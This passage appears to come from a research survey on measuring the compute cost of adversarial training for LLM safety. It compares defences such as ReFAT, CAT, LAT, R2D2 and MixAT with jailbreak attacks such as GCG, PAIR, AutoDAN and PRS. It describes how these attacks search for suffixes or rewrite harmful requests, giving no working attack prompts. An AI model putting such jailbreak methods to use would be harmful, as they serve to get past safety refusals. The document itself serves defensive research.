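Counting passes can also lead to mistakes in comparisons. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) proposes ReFAT, a method with no inner attack. ReFAT uses a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, computed as the difference between the average hidden states for a sample of each kind. Training removes this direction from the hidden states of some harmful requests, which makes them look harmless to the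 model, and teaches the model to refuse them anyway.

Yu and colleagues recompute the direction every four training steps, which adds half a forward pass per example on average. They list the following passes, which the table converts to FLOPs. The conversion treats every method in the table as training LoRA adapters, so each pass again takes 2NT FLOPs.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Compute per example | Relative to ReFAT |
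|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 4NT | 0.8 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 5NT | 1 |
| CAT | 11 | 11 | 44NT | 8.8 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 5,144NT | 1,029 |

Yu and colleagues say that ReFAT needs 10 times fewer total passes than CAT and LAT and 1,700 times fewer than R2D2. The ratio of 10 is a generous rounding of 8.8. The ratio of 1,700 counts only forward passes, since R2D2's 2,566 divided by ReFAT's 1.5 is 1,711. Including backward passes lowers it to 1,029, because ReFAT has nearly as many backward passes as forward ones, while R2D2 has very few relative to its forward passes.

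The count for CAT is also lower than the 48NT above because it includes one pass for the update instead of two. With full training, the update's backward pass takes 4NT, so ReFAT would take 7NT and CAT 46NT, and the ratio of CAT to ReFAT would fall to 6.6.

ReFAT uses little compute, but it doesn't seem to be a weak defence. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 13.3% of requests after ReFAT, 11.8% after CAT and 9.1% after LAT. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded on 11.5%, 16.1% and 20.7% respectively.

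*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports GPU time and estimated dollar costs. The method applies CAT's embedding attack to paraphrased requests in about half the batches and to the original requests in the rest. A separate language model writes the paraphrases, at less than $1 per run. An attacked example needs the same number of passes as in CAT, but it takes more compute if the paraphrase is longer than the original request, because T is larger.

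The MixAT paper describes MixAT as less expensive than CAT. On Zephyr-7B, using two A100 GPUs, MixAT took 4 hours and CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes. But MixAT trained for 300 steps and CAT for 760, so each MixAT step took about 1.5 times as long. On one H200 GPU, LAT finished sooner than MixAT, in 1 hour 40 minutes compared with 2 hours 5 minutes, but it trained for 100 steps, each about 2.4 times as long as a MixAT step.

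Even a few token-level attacks can add a lot of training time. Dékány and colleagues also timed a variant of MixAT in which 10% of the training samples included GCG suffixes, with 100 search steps instead of the usual 500. Training Zephyr-7B on one H200 took 16 hours with this variant, compared with 2 hours 5 minutes without the GCG samples. They call this a fivefold increase in one place and an eightfold increase in compute in another, and their timings support eightfold.

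## How should attacks found before training be charged?

CAT and LAT search for a new attack in every training step, so training on twice as many examples takes twice as much searching. R2D2 stores the attacks it finds and trains on them more than once, so its searching need not grow in proportion to the number of training examples. For one R2D2 run on Llama-3.1-8B, figures from He and colleagues imply a total of $1.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, or $3.75\times10^{15}$ per training example. The per-example figure would fall if the run trained for longer on the attacks it already had.

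### One GCG step

R2D2 finds its attacks with GCG. In the classification version, the suffix has ten tokens. At each step, the model runs forward on the current suffix and on 128 candidates with one token replaced. With one input-gradient pass for the shortlist, the total is

$$2\cdot 129\,NT + 2NT = 260NT$$

Counting the backward pass at 4NT, as Howe and colleagues do, raises the total by only 0.8%, to 262NT. A step takes 1,028NT with 512 candidates, as in the chat version of R2D2 that Xhonneux and colleagues analysed.

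### Two versions of R2D2

The original version in *HarmBench* keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step, it picks eight of them and runs five GCG steps on each, continuing from the stored suffix. Over 500 training steps, each place in the pool is updated about 22 times, for a total of about 111 GCG steps. Boreiko and colleagues run stand-alone GCG searches for 500 steps. Searching from scratch at that length for every attacked example would take 100 times as much compute as running five steps.

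Howe and colleagues instead finish each round's search before training. The search adds 200 attacks to a pool, and the model then trains on 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 can be attacked. The first four rounds use the whole pool, and later rounds favour attacks that are recent or cause a high loss. Five rounds produce 1,000 attacks and select them 2,800 times, so each attack appears in nearly three training sets on average.

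### A total or a share

Howe and colleagues report the total compute, search plus training. He and colleagues use the same version of R2D2 but divide its total by the amount of training:

$$C_{\text{per example}} = \frac{C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{search}}}{D_{\text{train}}/512}$$

$D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of tokens processed in training, so the denominator is the number of 512-token training examples.

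Two appendices of their paper describe the numerator differently. One applies 6ND to the total, while the other applies 6ND only to training and counts 2ND for each forward pass and each input-gradient pass in the search. The second description suits GCG, because GCG evaluates candidates with forward passes only. Counting 6ND for every candidate would roughly triple the search compute.

Under either description, training is a small part of the total. He and colleagues put it below 3% on every model, with the search accounting for the rest. The denominator, however, depends only on training. Each round has 200 weight updates, which gives the following numbers of examples.

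| Model | Rounds | Batch size | Training examples | R2D2 per example | LAT per example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 4 | 4,000 | 3,750.4 | 167.0 | 22 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 8 | 6,400 | 161.7 | 28.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 7 | 8 | 11,200 | 331.2 | 66.4 | 5.0 |

Compute figures are in trillions of FLOPs. Multiplying the R2D2 figures by the number of examples gives totals of $1.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs for Llama, $1.0\times10^{18}$ for Pythia and $3.7\times10^{18}$ for Qwen. The Pythia run took about 0.04% as much compute as pretraining the model, based on the formula Howe and colleagues use for pretraining compute.

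Llama's higher ratio comes partly from its batch size. He et al. used four examples per batch instead of eight because accuracy on clean text could otherwise collapse. This halved the number of training examples without reducing the search, which doubled R2D2's compute per example. With a batch size of eight and the same search, the ratio to LAT would have been about 11.

There are other reasonable denominators besides the number of examples processed. Each round builds a training set of 1,000 examples, but 200 updates process 800 examples on Llama and 1,600 on the other two models. One could also divide by the 200 new attacks per round, which measures the compute needed to find an attack and train on it. The next table shows how the ratio of R2D2 to LAT changes.

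| R2D2 total divided by | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples processed in training | 22 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Examples in the training sets | 18 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| New attacks found | 90 | 45 | 40 |

The first row is the most natural choice for comparing training steps, because LAT's figure also covers one processed example. But LAT generates a new attack for every example, so the last row is closer to a per-attack comparison.

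### How much searching did the runs do?

The published R2D2 figures are lower than the stated settings would give. GCG may take 11 steps per attack in the first round and three more in each later round. The table compares the published figures with a full search at 260NT per step, plus 6NT for training. The last column shows the average number of steps that the published figures imply.

| Model | Average steps allowed | Full search, trillion FLOPs per example | Published | Average steps implied |
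|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 4,270 | 3,750 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 15.5 | 340 | 162 | 7.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 20 | 1,040 | 331 | 6.3 |

The denominators don't seem to cause the gap. If training takes 6NT per example, its share of the published totals is 0.6% on Llama, 2.5% on Pythia and 2.9% on Qwen, all within the stated limit of 3%. Short texts can't explain the gap either, since they should affect all three models about equally.

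Early stopping might explain part of it. If GCG stops as soon as an attack works, the average search is shorter than the limit. Early stopping should then have shortened the search most on Llama, where GCG still succeeded on 58% of examples after R2D2 training, compared with 35% on Qwen and 19% on Pythia. However, the published figures show the smallest reduction on Llama.

He and colleagues don't explain the gap, and it affects the comparison more than any rule for counting the compute of a backward pass. With full searches, R2D2 would take 26 times as much compute per example as LAT on Llama, 12 times on Pythia and 16 times on Qwen. The Qwen ratio would be about three times the published one.

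### Training longer on the same pool

Suppose a run spends $S$ FLOPs on searching and then trains on $E$ examples. Its total compute and its compute per example are

$$C_{\text{total}} = S + 6NT\,E, \qquad C_{\text{per example}} = \frac{S}{E} + 6NT$$

More training raises the first figure and lowers the second. The table keeps the search from the published Llama run fixed and varies only the number of examples. All the runs except the one in the first row are hypothetical.

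| Training examples | Total FLOPs | Trillion FLOPs per example | Relative to LAT per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $1.50\times10^{19}$ | 3,750 | 22 |
| 8,000 | $1.51\times10^{19}$ | 1,887 | 11 |
| 40,000 | $1.58\times10^{19}$ | 396 | 2.4 |
| 104,000 | $1.73\times10^{19}$ | 166 | 1.0 |

Going from the first row to the last raises total compute by 15% but cuts compute per example by a factor of 23. R2D2 then appears to match LAT, although the run used more compute and found no new attacks.

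The per-example figure is useful for comparing two methods that train on the same number of examples, because its ratio between the methods equals the ratio of their totals. It is misleading if one method needs far fewer examples. If a paper reports search compute, training compute and the number of examples separately, readers can compare methods in both cases. They can't recover these numbers from the per-example figure alone.

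### Reusing attacks

Training repeatedly on the same attack requires no further search, so counting the search compute once gives the correct total. But the weights change while the suffix stays the same, so an attack that fooled the model in the first round may no longer fool it in the fifth. Training for many epochs on a fixed pool is therefore not equivalent to training on one that GCG keeps refreshing. The version by Howe and colleagues favors recent attacks, which is one way to limit this problem.

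The accounting is less clear when several runs share a pool of attacks. If a laboratory searches for attacks once and trains five versions of a model on them, counting a fifth of the search compute toward each run is a fair account of what the laboratory used. But someone who wants to reproduce one of the runs without access to the pool must do the whole search. Dividing the search compute also lowers the figure for a finished run whenever someone else uses its attacks. For comparing methods, it is better to charge each run for the full search and to state the additional compute of a repeat run separately.

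Reusing attacks across models spreads the search compute even further, but the attacks may not work as well. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, suffixes optimised on one model succeeded on 15% of harmful requests against Qwen3-8B. GCG run directly on the smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded on 36%. The two targets differ, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much less effective attacks become when transferred, but it does mean that 1,000 attacks found on another model may not replace 1,000 found on the model in training.

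In the extreme case, the attacks come from the internet. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a look-up table of ready-made attacks would count as zero FLOPs. They add that some published methods have a milder form of this problem because they start from prompts or suffixes that someone else prepared. One of these is PRS, which places a harmful request in a fixed template and improves a suffix by random search. In one successful example on Llama-2-7B, PRS took $10^{14}$ FLOPs, less than a third of what a single GCG step can take on a model of similar size.

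Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made attacks have limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. That makes the uncounted compute behind these attacks less important for an attacker, but not for adversarial training, whose purpose is to patch the model against known attacks. Counting zero FLOPs for the attacks is reasonable if they are public and anyone can use them. If the method's designers had to create them first, counting zero omits compute that the method requires.

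### Training a model to produce attacks

A learned attack generator uses compute in two stages, first in training and then in writing attacks. *AdvPrompter* (2024) trains a language model to read a harmful instruction and write a suffix for it. During training, the method's own search procedure finds good suffixes, and the model learns to produce them. The trained model can then write a suffix for an unseen instruction without a new search.

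*AdvPrompter* describes this as amortised optimisation: the generator solves many related problems during training so that later ones need little compute. If training the generator takes $G$ FLOPs, it writes $M$ attacks at $g$ FLOPs each, and each attack appears in $u$ training examples on average, the compute per example is

$$\frac{1}{u}\left(\frac{G}{M} + g\right) + 6NT$$

For example, if $G$ equals the compute of 1,000 GCG searches and writing a suffix takes almost no compute, the generator uses less total compute than GCG once it has written slightly more than 1,000 attacks. Reporting only $g$ would make each attack appear to take almost no compute, even if the generator wrote only a few.

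The saving applies to new problems of the same kind as those the generator was trained on. In adversarial training, the target model changes with every update, so the generator may need retraining as its old suffixes stop working, and each retraining adds to $G$.

### Failed attacks and early stopping

GCG uses compute even on examples where it never finds a working suffix, and the total should include that compute because nobody knows in advance which searches will fail. If a method keeps only successful attacks and 25% of its searches succeed, each attack in the pool takes the compute of four searches on average. Leaving out the failures would make training appear to use the least compute when the model is most robust, since that is when most searches fail.

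There is a reasonable argument for reporting successful searches separately, since a failed search can reflect a poorly chosen attack, and a reader may want to know how much compute it takes to find a working attack when one exists. But that figure is different from the compute of training. In the procedure of Howe and colleagues, failed attacks can also enter the pool and serve as training examples, so the searches that produced them aren't wasted.

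Early stopping makes the compute depend on robustness too. Suppose each GCG step has probability $p$ of producing a successful attack and the search may take up to $k$ steps. The expected number of steps is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}$$

With a limit of 20 steps, the expected number of steps is 4.9 when $p$ is 20% and 16.6 when $p$ is 2%. As training makes the model harder to fool, the same code with the same limit can take more than three times as much compute per attack. Howe and colleagues also raise the limit in later rounds because attacks of a fixed strength rarely succeed by then.

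An estimate based on the search limit is easy to reproduce but overstates the compute of a search that stops early. Recording the passes that actually ran is better, provided the paper gives the stopping rule. These rules vary widely. In the experiments of Boreiko and colleagues, GCG stops when the loss falls to 0.05, while PAIR stops when a judge model gives a high enough score. BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix token by token, originally stopped after one minute of running time. Boreiko and colleagues replaced that rule because it meant BEAST could not be compared with the other attacks.

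Stopping early saves compute, but it may also produce weaker training data. A suffix that barely changes the model's answer may be a less useful training example than one that GCG continued to improve.

### Cached prompt prefixes

A program running GCG can process the unchanged tokens before the suffix once and reuse the stored results for every candidate, as with latent attacks on the last tokens of a text. This is called KV caching because the stored results are the attention layers' keys and values.

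*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) includes this saving in its estimates. Its figure for a GCG step with 512 candidates on Llama-3.1-8B is $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, which works out to about 43 tokens per pass. Processing the whole prompt once takes $3.2\times10^{12}$ FLOPs, or about 213 tokens. Without the cache, the model would have to process at least those 213 tokens for every candidate, and the step would take about five times as much compute.

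The saving could be much larger in the classification experiments of He and colleagues, where texts have up to 512 tokens and suffixes have ten. Suppose each candidate requires computing only the last 16 tokens, which cover the suffix and a few fixed tokens after it. One GCG step then takes 260NT/32, or about 8.1NT. At the average of 14.9 steps implied for Llama, the comparison with LAT changes as follows.

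| Computation on Llama-3.1-8B | Without cache | With cache |
|---|---|---|
| One GCG step | 260NT | 8.1NT |
| One attack of 14.9 steps | 3,880NT | 123NT |
| R2D2 per training example | 977NT | 37NT |
| LAT per training example | 43.5NT | about 15NT |
| Ratio of R2D2 to LAT | 22 | about 2.5 |

The cached attack includes 2NT for processing the full text once, and four training examples share each attack. R2D2 with a cache would need less compute per example than LAT without one. If both methods used a cache, R2D2 would need about 2.5 times as much compute per example as LAT, down from 22 times. Caching helps R2D2 so much because it shortens the candidate passes, which make up nearly all of R2D2's compute.

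Counting the cached amount is right for a run that used a cache, since the skipped arithmetic never took place. It is harder to justify when comparing methods, because the result then depends on how much effort went into each program. Memory also limits how many candidates can run at once, and Boreiko and colleagues warn that caching can cause tokenisation problems, since a suffix converted to text and back may split into different tokens. The fairest comparison uses the cache for both methods or for neither.

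Compute also depends on the attack's position. If the attack comes at the start of a text, the model has to process every later token again for each candidate. Howe and colleagues found that these prefix attacks took so much more compute that they ran them with only one random seed. A formula that ignores caching would assign the same compute to a prefix and a suffix of the same length.

### Attacker and judge models

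The table uses Beyer and colleagues' per-step estimates for attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, multiplied by the largest number of steps in their experiments. Some attacks use models besides the target. AutoDAN evolves a set of handwritten prompts, using a model to paraphrase them. REINFORCE-GCG is a version of GCG that also generates answers and scores them with a judge model.

| Attack | FLOPs per step | Maximum steps | FLOPs for a full search |
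|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | $9.7\times10^{13}$ | 20 | $1.9\times10^{15}$ |
| BEAST | $2.2\times10^{14}$ | 40 | $8.8\times10^{15}$ |
| GCG | $3.3\times10^{14}$ | 250 | $8.3\times10^{16}$ |
| AutoDAN | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | 100 | $1.6\times10^{17}$ |
| REINFORCE-GCG | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | 250 | $3.5\times10^{17}$ |

Filling a pool with REINFORCE-GCG attacks could therefore take about 180 times as much compute as filling it with the same number of PAIR attacks. Comparing only the number of steps would give a factor of 12.5.

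PAIR needs little compute, even though a 13-billion-parameter attacker model, Vicuna, rewrites the request at each step. Counting only the target model's compute would make that amount look much smaller than it is. The target uses $6.2\times10^{12}$ FLOPs to read a prompt and write a 256-token answer, about a sixteenth of the compute for a PAIR step. The total must include the attacker model's compute because PAIR can't produce anything without that model.

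Judge models are harder to classify because the same judge can be part of an attack or part of its evaluation. A judge's compute counts toward the method if its verdict decides when a search stops or which attacks enter the pool, and toward the evaluation if it only measures robustness after training. Boreiko and colleagues use a similar rule, counting every model that helps produce the attack.

For small targets the judge can dominate. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that an attack using fixed templates takes 8.2 trillion FLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on a model with half a billion parameters. The target's own answer accounts for only about 0.25 trillion of this. The remainder, about 97%, comes from the judge, which has eight billion parameters. (Their stated judge input of roughly 2,000 tokens would take 32 trillion FLOPs, so the published total seems to assume a much shorter input.)

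R2D2 for classification doesn't need a judge, because the model's predicted label shows whether an attack worked and the candidate passes already compute that label. For chat models, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and using a judge for this during training adds compute that the classification figures don't include.

### Hyperparameter sweeps

Published compute figures usually cover the final run but not the runs used to choose its settings, such as the sweep that He and colleagues ran for LAT. The settings they chose for their three models include two attack layers and three limits on the size of the alteration. If they had tried just the six combinations of these on Qwen, in runs of equal length, the sweep would have taken 398 trillion FLOPs per training example, more than the 331 trillion they report for R2D2.

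Including the sweep in the total shows how much compute a new user might need to get the published robustness. But it would penalise careful researchers, since testing 20 settings instead of five would make the same method appear to need four times as much compute. Later users can also often start from the published settings without repeating the search. It is therefore best to report the sweep separately, with the number of runs and the compute of each.

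Methods that store attacks may have an advantage when tuning learning rates, because several runs could start with the same pool and repeat only the training. On Llama, training takes about 0.6% of the compute in an R2D2 run, so ten runs that shared all their attacks would need only about 5.5% more compute than one. R2D2 as normally run can't save this much, because after the first round each run searches for attacks on its own updated model. LAT has no stored attacks to share, so ten runs take ten times the compute of one.

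## Do FLOP estimates predict time and memory?

A FLOP estimate predicts which of two methods will run faster only if both use the GPU about equally well. When He and colleagues timed three language-model methods, one estimated saving was almost exactly right and another was three times too large. CAT was slower than LAT, although the formulas give CAT fewer FLOPs.

Arithmetic and time are related as follows:

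$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{FLOPs executed}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}\times\text{utilisation}}$$

A FLOP estimate can be misleading if the GPU executes more operations than the formula counts, or if one method has lower utilisation than the other, where utilisation is the share of the GPU's theoretical top speed that a program reaches.

### Measured step times

He and colleagues ran their tests on H200 GPUs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, with texts of up to 512 tokens and eight attack steps. After five warm-up steps, they averaged their measurements across 100 training steps on Pythia-1.4B and 50 on Qwen-2.5-3B. Each batch had eight examples on Pythia and four on Qwen.

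The table combines their measurements with FLOP estimates for a whole batch, assuming every text has 512 tokens. LAT-ReFT is their own method. The CAT estimate uses eight attack steps to match the timing.

| Model | Method | Trillion FLOPs per step | Seconds per step | Trillion FLOPs per second | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | CAT | 215 | 0.791 | 271 | 25.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 229 | 0.652 | 351 | 25.4 |
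| Pythia-1.4B | LAT-ReFT | 157 | 0.444 | 353 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | CAT | 253 | 0.861 | 294 | 51.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LAT | 266 | 0.647 | 411 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LAT-ReFT | 157 | 0.565 | 278 | 14.8 |

On Pythia, LAT-ReFT took 31.8% less time than LAT, and the estimated saving was 31.5%. On Qwen, it took 12.7% less time, and the estimated saving was 41%. He and colleagues attribute the gap on Qwen to fixed and implementation-dependent costs, such as synchronisation, memory operations and kernel launches. (A kernel is a small program that the GPU runs for an operation, and starting each one takes a little time.)

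Fixed overhead could explain part of the gap. *mLoRA* (2023) reports that kernel launches made up 10% of the total overhead when fine-tuning a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Qwen has more layers than Pythia and its batches were half the size, so launches may have mattered more for Qwen.

But fixed overhead that is the same for both methods can't fully explain the mismatch between estimated FLOPs and measured time. On Qwen, a LAT step uses an estimated 109 trillion more FLOPs than a LAT-ReFT step but took only 0.082 seconds longer. If the fixed overhead were equal, the GPU would have done the extra arithmetic at about 1,300 trillion FLOPs per second, well above its peak of about 835 trillion. Either LAT-ReFT has overhead that LAT lacks, or LAT-ReFT saved less arithmetic in the timed runs than estimated.

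The timed runs may have differed from the main experiments. He and colleagues call the timed configurations "matched", which may mean that both methods attacked the same layer on Qwen, unlike in the main experiments. The estimated saving would then be only 32% to 34%. It is also unclear whether the timed LAT-ReFT used the pruned surrogate. If it did not, and the layers were the original ones, the estimated savings would be 30% on Qwen and 19% on Pythia, so the close match on Pythia would disappear.

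### Why was CAT slower than LAT?

With eight attack steps, the formulas give CAT 6% fewer FLOPs than LAT on Pythia and 5% fewer on Qwen. But CAT took 21% longer per step on Pythia and 33% longer on Qwen. He et al. don't explain this reversal.

The LoRA adapters are a likely cause. LAT has no adapters, while every pass in CAT goes through them, including those in the attack. The adapter sizes that He and colleagues report match rank-16 adapters on every matrix in the attention and MLP blocks. If the adapters slowed every pass as much as they slowed the single layer that Zhu and colleagues measured, CAT's step would take about 50% longer than LAT's, more than enough to explain the reversal.

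Zhu and colleagues also report how strongly memory traffic limits these adapters. A rank-16 adapter multiplication does at most 16 FLOPs for each byte it moves to or from memory, but an H100 GPU needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. In their profile of a forward pass, multiplying by the frozen matrix took only 59% of the time, while the adapter's multiplications took 11% and simple operations on each number, such as scaling and adding, took 30%.

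The slowdown from LoRA may be worse in an attack than in ordinary training, because an attack step doesn't compute the large weight-gradient products that LoRA avoids in training. Ko found that LoRA lengthened the forward pass by 37% to 77% and the backward pass by at most 24% compared with full fine-tuning, whose backward pass includes those products.

Quantisation could also have contributed. He and colleagues trained their final CAT models on a 4-bit backbone, and if they timed the same setup, the GPU had to convert the weights in every pass. The timings may also cover different work, since they timed whichever region of the training code each implementation already marked for measurement.

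### A test with the opposite error

Extra arithmetic can also take less time than a FLOP count predicts. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train models that read text and images to ignore whichever is irrelevant to a question. They apply PGD to the embeddings and estimate that adversarial training with one attack step takes 1.66 times the FLOPs of ordinary fine-tuning.

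That estimate is too low because it omits the attack's input gradient and counts the final backward pass for only one set of examples, when the pass covers both clean and attacked examples. With both corrections, adversarial training takes the equivalent of 8 forward passes and ordinary fine-tuning takes 3, a ratio of 2.7.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, hours | Adversarial training, hours | Ratio | Extra hours per attack step |
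|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.5 | 3–3.5 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 6–6.5 | 1.5–1.6 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10 | 13–14 | 1.3–1.4 | 1 |

The FLOP count predicts that each attack step will add 67% to the time for ordinary fine-tuning. In practice, each step added 33% on the smallest model and 10% on the largest.

Cai and colleagues say the increase is modest because the attack uses only forward passes. This can't be right, since computing a gradient for the embeddings requires a backward pass through the language model. More likely, their runs kept some of the data structures used in training in the computer's main memory to save GPU memory. Moving this data to and from the GPU slows down ordinary fine-tuning too. An attack step avoids some of these transfers because it doesn't update the weights, so it adds relatively little time.

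### Memory can rule out a method

LAT-ReFT's peak memory was 57% lower than LAT's on Pythia and 74% lower on Qwen, a much larger reduction than in FLOPs or time. Memory can determine whether a method runs on a given GPU. The L40S, which He and colleagues used for some other experiments, has 48 GB. At the batch size used for timing, LAT-ReFT would fit on it when training Qwen, but CAT and LAT would not. Smaller batches might make them fit, but with lower utilisation.

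Trainable weights take much more memory than frozen ones because training also stores their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Zhu and colleagues put the usual requirement at 16 bytes per trainable weight and 2 per frozen weight. The Llama classifier has 7.5 billion parameters, so it would need 120 GB with full training and 15 GB with a frozen backbone, excluding activations.

However, freezing the weights doesn't explain all of the saving, because CAT also freezes them and used almost as much memory as LAT. Qwen's frozen weights take only about 6 GB in 16-bit form, so most of CAT's 51 GB must have held activations and other temporary data.

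The adapters may explain the difference between CAT and LAT-ReFT. LoRA has to keep the input to every adapted layer until the backward pass, because the gradient for an adapter's first matrix depends on that input. With ReFT at layer 18, the outer update doesn't need the activations from the layers below.

Lower memory use can also save time by allowing larger batches, which usually raise utilisation. The timings don't include this benefit because all three methods used the same batch size on each model.

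### Recomputed activations

Programs that recompute activations to save memory execute more operations than the formulas count. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) therefore distinguishes model FLOPs, the operations needed for one forward and backward pass, from hardware FLOPs, which also include recomputation.

Full recomputation adds a forward pass, which raises the compute of ordinary training by a third. The proportional increase is larger for a PGD step on the embeddings, which goes from 4ND to 6ND, or up by half, because the step computes no weight gradients. Recomputing only selected activations can add much less. The selective method in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* adds about 2% at 512 tokens and a width of 4,096.

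Full recomputation would reverse the estimated order of CAT and LAT. On Qwen with eight attack steps, CAT's estimate would rise from 40NT to 60NT. LAT's would rise less, from 42NT to 58NT, because its attack would recompute only the layers above layer 8. Recomputation probably didn't cause the measured reversal, because CAT's high memory use suggests that it stored its activations instead of recomputing them.

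Leaving out recomputation also understates GPU utilisation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run whose reported utilisation was 26%, while hardware counters on the GPU measured 34%. After the operators included the recomputed forward pass, the reported figure rose to 33%.

### Utilisation

Marius Hobbhahn trained 13 image classifiers on a P100 GPU and found that most utilisation rates were between 0.3 and 0.75. The same number of FLOPs takes 2.5 times as long at a utilisation of 0.3 as at 0.75. Processing one image at a time was much less efficient than processing a batch.

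Rates can be lower in recent large-scale training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on B300 GPUs and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. These figures exclude recomputation, so the hardware may have done more arithmetic than they include.

Low utilisation doesn't mean that the GPU is idle. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that a GPU can appear busy while it mostly waits for data from memory.

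Running time also depends on which operations can run in parallel. Each PGD step needs the alteration from the previous step, so ten steps must run one after another. The 128 candidates in a GCG step don't depend on one another, so they can run as one large batch if memory allows. GCG may therefore complete more FLOPs per second than PGD when there are few training examples per batch. This advantage should shrink with more examples per batch, because each PGD step then has enough work to fill the GPU.

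### Errors in the counts themselves

Counting operations with a profiler avoids some assumptions, but profilers are not always accurate. Three of the tools Hobbhahn tried could count only the forward pass. A profiler that also covered the backward pass missed some operations and counted others several times, including one operation that it counted 16 times in one network.

Hobbhahn noticed the problem because the count for 64 images wasn't 64 times the count for one. Once the duplicates were removed, the ratio of backward to forward FLOPs was mostly around 2:1, but the missing operations still distorted some results. Two networks seemed to have utilisation below 0.04, which Hobbhahn attributes to miscounting rather than real inefficiency.

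A program that counts its own passes can also miscount them. Howe and colleagues found that their code sometimes undercounted the FLOPs of attacks when it ran on several GPUs. The bug affected only their largest Pythia model, which has 11.6 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues corrected the largest model's compute figure by hand, scaling it until its share of pretraining compute matched the other models' shares. Pythia models of all sizes were pretrained on the same number of tokens, so the formulas imply that attacks with the same number of steps should take the same share of pretraining compute on each. The correction is sensible, but the corrected figure is no longer an independent measurement because it relies on the formulas that a measurement would test.

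### Are FLOPs still the right unit?

Ehghaghi and colleagues defend FLOPs as a measure of what an attack itself requires. The choice of GPU, kernels and batch size can change running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack harder. They can also add up gradient steps, calls to an attacker model and judge queries in FLOPs.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single measure of efficiency is sufficient, because FLOPs, parameter counts and speed can rank the same models differently. FLOPs ignore memory access and whether operations can run in parallel. Measured speed reflects both, but it also depends on the hardware and the programmer's skill. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also warns that FLOP counts often fail to predict real-world efficiency.

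Ehghaghi and colleagues also argue that FLOPs convert into time, energy or money through a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract, so ranking methods by FLOPs also ranks them by these other measures. This holds only if the factor is the same for every method. In He and colleagues' test on Qwen, LAT completed 411 trillion estimated FLOPs per second and CAT 294 trillion on the same type of GPU, so LAT took less time despite using more estimated FLOPs.

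Large differences in FLOPs are a much safer guide to which method is faster than small ones. Differences in utilisation are unlikely to cancel the 22-fold ratio between R2D2 and LAT on Llama. But if both methods use a cache, the ratio is about 2.5, which is only as large as the range of utilisation that Hobbhahn found on one GPU. In that case, only a timing could show which method is faster.

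## When does the choice of convention change a conclusion?

The choice of counting convention can change a paper's conclusions when it multiplies the compared figures by different factors. Doubling every figure can leave the conclusions intact, but a change of a third can reverse a ranking if it affects some figures more than others.

Suppose a model's loss $L$ falls as a power of training compute $C$, so that $L = A\,C^{-p}$. If a new convention multiplies every compute figure by a constant $c$, so that $C' = cC$, the relationship becomes

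$$L = A\,c^{\,p}\,(C')^{-p}$$

Changing every compute count by the same factor, as when a multiply-add is counted as one operation instead of two, moves the curve sideways on logarithmic axes and keeps its slope at $-p$. If the factor grows with the budget, for example in proportion to $C^{s}$, the slope becomes $-p/(1+s)$. If the factor differs between two methods, it can reverse their ranking.

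### How much can the price of an input gradient change?

If a method has $k$ PGD steps and uses $uND$ FLOPs for everything else, counting each input gradient as 4ND instead of 2ND raises its total from $(4k+u)ND$ to $(6k+u)ND$, which is always less than 1.5 times as much. The ratio between two such methods' totals therefore changes by a factor of less than 1.5 in either direction, so the choice of convention can't change which method uses more compute if their totals differ by a factor of 1.5 or more.

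The choice of convention can reverse a conclusion that rests on a small difference in compute. The table shows compute in multiples of NT, using the formulas of He and colleagues for CAT and LAT with eight attack steps for both.

| Model | CAT, gradient as 2ND | LAT, gradient as 2ND | CAT, gradient as 4ND | LAT, gradient as 4ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43.5 | 56 | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 42 | 56 | 54 |
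| Pythia-1.4B | 40 | 42.7 | 56 | 55.3 |

CAT needs less compute than LAT on all three models under the convention that counts fewer FLOPs for the backward pass, but LAT needs less on Qwen and Pythia under the convention that counts more. CAT's gradients go through every layer while LAT's stop partway, so counting more FLOPs for the backward pass adds more to CAT's total.

When the compute gap between two methods is large, other choices matter much more than the FLOP convention. R2D2 uses about 22 times as much compute per example as LAT on Llama, according to the published figures.

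| Change to the count | Ratio of R2D2 to LAT |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Multiply-add as one operation | 22 |
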